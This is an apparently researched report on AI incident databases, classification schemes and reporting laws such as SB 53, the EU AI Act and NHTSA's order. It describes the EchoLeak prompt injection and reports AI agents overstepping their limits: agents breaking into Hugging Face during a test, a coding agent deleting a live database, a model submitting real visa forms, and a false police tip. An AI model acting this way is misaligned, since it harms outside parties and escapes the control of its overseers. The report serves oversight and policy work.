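McGregor took the idea of a shared identifier from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives a number to each publicly known software security flaw. A software maker announcing a fix, a researcher and a scanning tool can then all use the same number for the same flaw. The list does little more than that, and other organisations use the numbers to add severity scores or publish research. In 2020 it contained 141,076 flaws.

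McGregor gave each AI incident a number. The incidents originally had no titles, because accounts of an event change as people learn more, and companies and their critics would have struggled to agree on one.

A CVE number refers to a flaw in a particular product, while an AI incident number refers to an event. A company that reads about a new CVE can check whether it uses the affected version and install the fix if there is one. Suppose police arrest an innocent man because of a mistaken face match. Another police force can't tell from the incident number whether its own software has the same fault. The cause may have been the model, a blurred photograph or an officer who ignored the instructions, and there may be nothing to fix in the software. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already warned that the limitations of AI systems are not perfectly analogous to security flaws.

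The two collections also differ in how much harm they represent. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws on the CVE list, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A long CVE list therefore shows that people have been searching for flaws, while most entries in the AI Incident Database describe harm that has already happened.

### More records than repairs

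Developments in 2026 show that even a well-established list doesn't ensure that anyone fixes what is on it. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year, more than twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025 and about 70% as many as the whole list contained when McGregor used it as a model. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Anthropic has published a ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software, as part of an effort called Project Glasswing. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

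| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the program's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only about 4% of the 5,276 valid entries counted as fixed. Anthropic had found about 30,000 more possible flaws that were not yet in the ledger. Between early September and early November, its total grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

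The review understates how many flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws as fixed by maintainers, including the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, advertised its products at the end of the review. Still, the 629 fixed flaws are only about one in eight of the 5,087 that the dashboard lists as reported.

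People are now the bottleneck because they have to check each finding and fix the real flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving them to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities.

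Delay is also becoming more dangerous, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) mentions serious flaws that were still not public after the 90-day deadline.

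These backlogs built up even though most reports in the field concern a specific piece of code and go to a known maintainer. Someone who records an AI incident from a news story may not know which model was involved or who could correct it.

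## What counts as an AI incident, and how is one recorded?

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted on Facebook a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake. The newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

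The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 72. The case is fairly clear because the software made an identifiable mistake and somebody suffered as a result. Even so, the organisations that keep incident records would each describe it differently, and if the facts were slightly different, they would disagree about whether it was an incident.

### Three definitions

Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Three of the main collections each use their own.

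The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". It uses the term *issue* for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss, a hazard. The OECD spent more than 18 months on these definitions, according to its *Name it to tame it*. Laws use narrower terms, such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident".

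The third collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm.

The definitions differ first on whether harm must have occurred. Here is roughly how they would apply to Incident 72 and to three invented variations on it:

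| Version of the story | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the man | incident | incident | incident |
| An Arabic-speaking officer stops the arrest at the last moment | incident (near harm) | hazard | incident, if it becomes public and counts as a disruption or crisis |
| The software recognises that its translation is doubtful and withholds it | usually not an incident | possibly a hazard | probably not an incident |
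| A researcher shows that the software makes such mistakes | issue | hazard, if harm is plausible | possibly a controversy |

The second and third rows differ because Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't. The rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked. It also leaves out some of the events that aviation records, even though a safeguard that activates every day may be a sign of a problem.

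The definitions also differ in which harms count. Atherton and McGregor include financial loss, damage to a reputation and interference with civil liberties, which clearly covers a wrongful arrest. They exclude ordinary inconvenience, so a chatbot outage doesn't qualify even if thousands of people complain. The OECD lists four groups of harm: to health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. The arrest would probably fall under rights, but somebody would have to judge whether the police violated the man's rights or made an honest mistake. His distress could count separately, because the OECD treats psychological harm as harm to health. The AIAAIC definition doesn't list kinds of harm.

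The definitions also differ on how closely the AI must be involved. Editors at the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. It appears that the harm in Incident 72 would not have, although the photograph alone might have worried the police because, according to a news report in the database, attackers had used similar bulldozers. The OECD also counts harm from developing a system, such as training a model on copyrighted text without permission. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, collecting data for AI training does not by itself make an event an AI incident. AIAAIC has the widest scope because it covers "AI, algorithms, and automation". If the lender's original hand-written program had wrongly refused someone, AIAAIC could have recorded it.

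### From a news story to an incident number

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which also invites doubtful cases. A report is a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's statement. An incident is the editors' own short account of an event, and it can be based on many reports.

Suppose someone submits Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*. The form asks for the article's web address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor then checks five things:

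1. Does the article describe a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm or near harm?
5. Does at least one source adequately support the story?

Many submissions to the AI Incident Database do not qualify as incidents. One article described a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone. Another reported that small changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system, but nobody had exploited the weakness. Editors can keep such articles as "issues" instead of incidents.

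The Gizmodo article passes, so the editor searches the existing incidents for the company, the place and distinctive phrases. Incident 72 already covers the arrest, so the editor adds the article to it as another report. Reports of a later apology or lawsuit would go there too, as consequences of the same event. If the same software led to another man's arrest in the same way, that would be a "variant", a separate event with the same system and similar causes and harms. If no existing incident had matched, the editor would have created a new one with the next number.

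Matching is harder when the reports disagree. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. Two headlines about the accident gave different figures, one with 54 workers treated and the other with 24 sent to hospital. Editors match such reports by hand. Russo and colleagues tested software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by how similar their numbers are to the new report's. An editor would still choose the match from that ranking. On data from 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, the rankings improved by 15 to 25 percentage points when the software used descriptions as well as titles.

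For a new incident, the editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The date should be the day of the event, and the editor uses an article's publication date only as a last resort. Words such as "reportedly" mark claims that nobody has established, since the editors do not investigate events themselves. The main fields for Incident 72, from AI Incident Database's *Palestinian Facebook users*, are:

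| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest |
| Date | 17 October 2017 |
| Developer | Facebook |
| Deployer | Facebook |
| Harmed parties | an unnamed Palestinian Facebook user; Palestinian, Arabic-speaking and all Facebook users |
| Reports | 26 |

Even this record has a small error. Its description gives "hurt them" as the Hebrew translation, but press reports give that as the English one. Readers can catch this because the record's sources are attached.

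The "deployer" entry matters more. Atherton and McGregor's current definition includes anyone who intentionally used the system in the real world, so an editor today could also list the Israeli police, who chose to rely on the translation. Because the record doesn't list them, a researcher who searched the deployers for police forces would miss one of the clearest examples of police relying on faulty AI.

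### A monitor that reads the news

The OECD runs its own collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, with far less human work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

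The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority classification. An event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in the country, type of harm and severity. It also compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether they belong together.

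The monitor's obvious advantage is speed. The OECD gives its average output as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. Even at the lower rate, it would add as many entries in five months as the AI Incident Database had collected in total by March 2026, though the monitor's count includes hazards.

However, the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. If the man in Incident 72 had sued Facebook a month after his arrest, an editor at the AI Incident Database would have added the news to the existing record, but the monitor might have created a second incident. Like the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository relies on people to choose its entries.

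### Classification by harm and by cause

Classifying incident records makes them more useful, because researchers can then find similar cases without guessing which words journalists used. One main kind of classification sorts incidents by the harm they did, and the other sorts them by what caused them.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed a scheme for classifying harm that separates tangible harm, which is observable, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists four things the scheme requires: someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. A second scheme, from researchers at MIT, sorts risks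 into seven broad domains and 24 subdomains.

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme covers an incident's causes by recording what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" because the technical cause is seldom clear from news reports. MIT's causal scheme is simpler and records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

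These are plausible labels for Incident 72, chosen here as an illustration:

| Scheme | Sorts by | Plausible label | Where classifiers could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | harm | intangible harm to the man's rights | hours of lost work could be a tangible loss |
| MIT domain | harm | false or misleading information | it could also be over-reliance on AI, or worse performance for Arabic speakers |
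| Goals, Methods and Failures | cause | goal: translation (known); failure: weak handling of Arabic dialects (potential) | Facebook's algorithms were proprietary, so outsiders can only suggest a technical cause |
| MIT causal | cause | AI, unintentional, after deployment | the police made the arrest, so the cause could be human |

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme covers technical failures, so it has no good place for the most preventable cause, which was that nobody who could read Arabic checked the post. An engineer who used only this scheme might try to improve the translation and never consider how police use it. MIT's causal scheme can record that people were responsible, but someone who classified the cause as "AI" would hide that.

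No labeling scheme covers the whole database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had Goals, Methods and Failures labels. Both schemes are optional, and people have to read the sources to apply the labels. Some incidents also don't fit the labels. For example, a convincing deepfake used for fraud involves no technical failure, because the software did what its designers intended.

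Careful annotators disagree too. CSET's team rewrote its definitions and added examples, which reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them. Paeth and colleagues attribute these differences partly to annotators' cultural and personal experience. The database hosts several schemes for this reason, and Sidhu and colleagues consider the variety useful because the schemes answer different questions. They worry more that categories will go out of date. A scheme that had sorted incidents by technology before the current type of language model existed would now have to put most new cases under "other".

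MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to full coverage. It uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database under both MIT schemes, rate the severity of each in ten categories of harm and report how confident the classification is. According to the AI Incident Database, a model can also reclassify old records after a scheme is improved, which would take people a long time to do. But the model relies on the same news reports that people use. If none of them explains why Facebook's software confused a greeting with a threat, any cause the model assigns is a guess.

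### The editors' hard cases

Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of event that are hard to record under any scheme, sometimes because facts are missing. Editors rarely know which version of a model a company was using or how many people it affected. Companies know more, but they may not have kept logs, and customers may have altered the system. Even complete records may not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps to remain even if the law requires companies to report incidents.

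Other harms are spread over many people. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. It is hard to identify any one viewer the videos harmed, although the effect on the country may have been serious. The editors record such cases but admit they are among the hardest to compare with others.

The victims are easier to identify in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The database records all of this as a single incident, Incident 101. Paeth and colleagues found it equally hard to decide when the algorithm entered the process and when the harm ended. They could instead have treated each family as a separate incident,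 which would have shown the scale better but required details that the sources don't give.

Repeated events cause a similar problem. According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*, Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day. If one in a million translations had made a harmless post look threatening, that would have been 4,500 mistakes a day. The database has 26 reports about one such mistake because it led to an arrest and a newspaper found out. Variants were meant to handle repetition, but editors often can't tell whether two events had the same cause. Two crashes of the same car model may look alike in the news even if one car braked for no reason and the other misread a stop sign.

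Campaigns make incidents even harder to separate. A disinformation operation may produce hundreds of fake videos over several years. Under the 2026 guide, editors may record the whole operation as one incident and a single video as another if it had its own victim or consequences. This makes both easier to find, but anyone who adds up incidents may count the same harm twice.

### How large the database is

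In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to MIT tracker figures that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. That averages about four reports per incident, though Incident 72 has 26.

By 21 September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* displayed an Incident 1697 and a report numbered 7977. These numbers are identifiers rather than totals, and editors retire some of them when they merge duplicates. Report numbers can also belong to issues, which have no incident. The database has clearly grown since March, but these numbers don't show by how much.

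Incident numbers don't follow the order of events either. Incident 1690 was added in September 2026, but it concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife, and whose arrest was in the news in October 2022. A burst of new numbers may therefore mean that an editor has been adding old stories.

### What AI agents add

The fields for Incident 72 suit software that produces one output for a person to act on. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, use other programs and read material from strangers before anything goes wrong, so investigators can learn much less from its final output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that they look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model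 to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent found. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent has a mind like a person's.

They apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything in it. Microsoft fixed the weakness after they reported it. The public knows only part of the explanation:

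| Kind of cause | What outsiders know | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's filters stopped neither the email nor the leak | the design of the filters and a record of how Microsoft changed them |
| Context | an attacker could put instructions in an inbox that Copilot read | the full text of the email and everything else Copilot received |
| Cognitive error | the model obeyed the hidden instructions | its written reasoning, which might show whether it mistook them for the user's request |

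Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to keep three kinds of evidence: logs of all inputs and outputs for each part of the agent, documents on how the system was built and changed, and details of the tools it used. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't systematically collect any of these. Logs also contain a lot of private information, so companies delete them. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping most inputs and outputs for 30 days. Some approved customers can arrange for none to be stored. If an incident were discovered two months later, the best evidence might already be gone. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

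A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), tries to record as much about each incident as public sources allow. It began with 602 candidate events from sources such as security advisories, court records and the press, and has 487 records after duplicates were merged. Each record quotes a source and has fields for how independently the agent acted, what triggered the event, which part of the system was involved and whether any safeguard worked. Another field shows whether the agent itself acted or a person acted on its output, as the police did in Incident 72.

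The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database, although it had repeated instructions not to change anything. That counts as realised harm. EchoLeak counts as demonstrated, because nobody has documented a customer who lost data. The OECD would call it a hazard, and under Atherton and McGregor's rules it would generally be an issue. The distinction affects most of the registry:

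| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a weakness responsibly, usually so that the vendor could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that this percentage depends mostly on who publishes what. If security researchers disclosed another 200 weaknesses next year, the percentage would fall even if agents did more damage. The second row is more useful to people who design tests. Kumar and colleagues examined a well-known set of 1,054 tests for agents and found that every one involved an attacker, so none would catch an agent that deletes a database unprompted.

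One person assigned or settled the registry's labels. A second reviewer checked them but could see the first person's choices, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. The authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect.

The registry's most important result may be how much information is missing. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record which tools each agent could use, but that field is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. The companies that build and run the agents are the most likely to have the missing information.

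## When must AI failures be reported by law, and how did the rules fare in 2026?

Lawmakers have begun to require companies that build and run AI systems to report some of the information missing from public databases. The main US precedent concerns cars. In June 2021 NHTSA, the road safety agency, issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required carmakers and operators of self-driving cars to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving, where software does all the driving, and driver assistance, where software steers and brakes while a person remains responsible.

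Under the original order, a company had one day from learning of a serious crash to report it, and had to send an update on the tenth day. A crash counted as serious if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle needed towing, an airbag inflated, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies reported less serious crashes of fully automated cars once a month. NHTSA relaxed these rules in 2025:

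| | 2021 order | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a serious crash | one day, then an update | five days |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only serious result is a tow | report | no report |
| Minor crash of a fully automated car | monthly report | monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000 |

The company has to report even if it believes its software did nothing wrong. The order applies if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the company must still report if the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. Anyone can check whether an airbag inflated, so there is little room to argue about whether a crash counts.

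### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

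Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline. Its written account described the impact but omitted the dragging, which employees already knew about. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video in online meetings. Connection problems probably kept the regulators from seeing all of it, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless car permits three weeks after the crash.

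In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November, in an agreement with the Department of Justice, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. These sums were small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits did far more to stop Cruise's business than the penalties did.

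The order got Cruise to file a report on time but did not ensure that the report was complete. Other evidence exposed the omission, including a video and an injured woman whom firefighters had to free from under the car. But when an AI agent does something wrong during a company's internal test, the company's own logs may be the only record.

### The AI rules side by side

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, since a law on AI in general can't rely on anything as easy to check as an airbag. The AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

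Article 73 of the Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to report such incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, so the rule would cover the lender's model if the lender did business in the EU. If the penalty for southerners broke EU equality law, the lender would have up to 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. But the lender would first have to notice the problem and accept that the model probably caused a breach.

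Article 55 sets a second duty, for developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives exact deadlines. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, although the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches.

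California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's law. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The main duties compare as follows:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
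|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU, Article 55 | developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
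| California, SB 53 | developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | takes effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026. That year the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 73 has nothing to cover. Meanwhile, the general reporting duties in force in the EU and the United States cover only the largest models.

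### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known incident of 2026 involved exactly such models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during a security evaluation. California officials said that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, relates. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and comparing them with the breach shows why:

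| SB 53 requires a report if | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | no known injury |
| the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | loss of control, but no known injury |
| a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | well short of a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
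| a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | arguable |

The fourth row does not require an injury. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but a test of hacking skill may not qualify. Someone would also have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely found a way out. The office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan therefore considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year had to be reported, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

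The high threshold is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that later policies need not rest on guesses. If that is the purpose, an agent's escape that harms nobody is among the most useful incidents a government could learn of, because the government can still act before somebody dies. The Carnegie report itself recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

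SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the breach. It would have required a report within 72 hours when, for instance, a model's unrequested actions demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A report to the EU could therefore do nothing to help another company prevent the same escape.

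In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security and risks of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the breach (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state still has to prove this in court.

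The state could investigate OpenAI without a mandatory incident report because the breach was already public. A reporting law matters most for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. GovAI's list of how the public learned of the recent incidents includes no mandatory reports, only disclosures by independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents broke into.

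Disclosure also prompted other developers to look for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that a report about one company's failure can help another, though it came from publicity rather than a reporting law.

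### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them.

In the first episode, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

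In the second, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. No one is known to have been harmed, but such a tip could lead officers to question or arrest an innocent person.

The tip shows a weakness in laws that count reporting deadlines from discovery. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. If it had applied here, and Anthropic had found the tip on 25 September, a report on 10 October would have been on time, more than two months after the event. NHTSA's order also counts from the day a company learns of a crash, but a crash that puts someone in hospital rarely goes unnoticed for long. A model can send a message to a stranger without anyone at the company seeing it. A short deadline is therefore of little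 use unless developers must also monitor what their agents do.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

After Anthropic's disclosures, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Congress has not made such disclosure a legal requirement.

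On 16 October, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which protects civilian computer networks. The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. Its practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

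The most useful part may be the definition of a *control incident*: an agent takes significant actions without instruction and, in doing so, compromises limits its operator set on the task or measures meant to keep people in charge. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

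The agencies distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | yes | yes |
| Anthropic's model submits real visa forms | yes, if significant | probably not, since no system was compromised |
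| An attacker's email makes an assistant leak confidential files | no, because the attacker instructed it | yes |
| The lender's model penalises southerners | no, because it stayed within its task | no |

The third row is based on a footnote, under which the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's hidden instructions or from a backdoor that someone deliberately put in the model. The distinction helps engineers choose a remedy. A company needs better defences against attackers after the third kind of event, but tighter limits on what its own agents can access after the first two.

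This definition also fills a gap in reporting, since a firm that used only the standard cybersecurity definition might never have recorded the visa forms. However, it depends on what counts as "significant". Companies have to set their own criteria and severity scores for now, so one that wanted to record fewer incidents could set a high threshold. The agencies list shared scores as future work.

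Under the practices, companies should notify the government and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Before letting the agents resume, they should reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report suspicious activity. The Philadelphia police could have reported the tip through such a channel if they had known that it came from an AI model and whose model it was.

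Coordinating with affected people is also voluntary, which leaves them in a weak position. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) considers them dangerously exposed. The practices themselves give a company such as Hugging Face no right to be notified or to see the logs it would need to find out what an intruding agent took.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

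GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants binding rules to cover much of the same ground. Each of its recommendations corresponds to something that went wrong, or nearly did, in 2026. The right-hand column gives one example for each:

| Recommendation | Why it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | the false tip might have led to an arrest but apparently did not |
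| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | the Hugging Face breach began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | researchers who looked into the breach could examine only the questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | the police could not tell who had sent the tip |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Anthropic found the tip about two months later |
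| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | a company may fear that its report will be used against it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies follow them and share the lessons | an EU notification does not have to reach other developers |

The second recommendation marks a change in thinking. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had called for a legally mandated system modelled on those in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but only for incidents after deployment. That limit seemed natural when the worry was about products in use, but the 2026 incidents began in tests and still had victims outside the company.

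Near misses are the hardest item to write into law. There is a strong case for including them, since aviation has learned from events that hurt nobody, and the definition that Wei and Heim use for AI also includes events that "did or could have caused harm". But agents in testing may attempt forbidden actions thousands of times a day, and a barrier that blocks each attempt is working as intended. If every attempt counted as a near miss, officials would receive more reports than they could handle. The law could require immediate reports only when the last barrier or luck prevented the harm, and monthly totals for the rest. NHTSA already separates serious and minor crashes in this way.

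Independent investigation would address the problem the Cruise case exposed. An investigator with the power to demand logs could compare them with the company's account, as the NTSB did after the Uber crash. That power is of little use if the logs are gone, so the third and fifth recommendations depend on each other. Under the 30-day policy Ezell and colleagues cite, most records of a July event would have been gone by late September.

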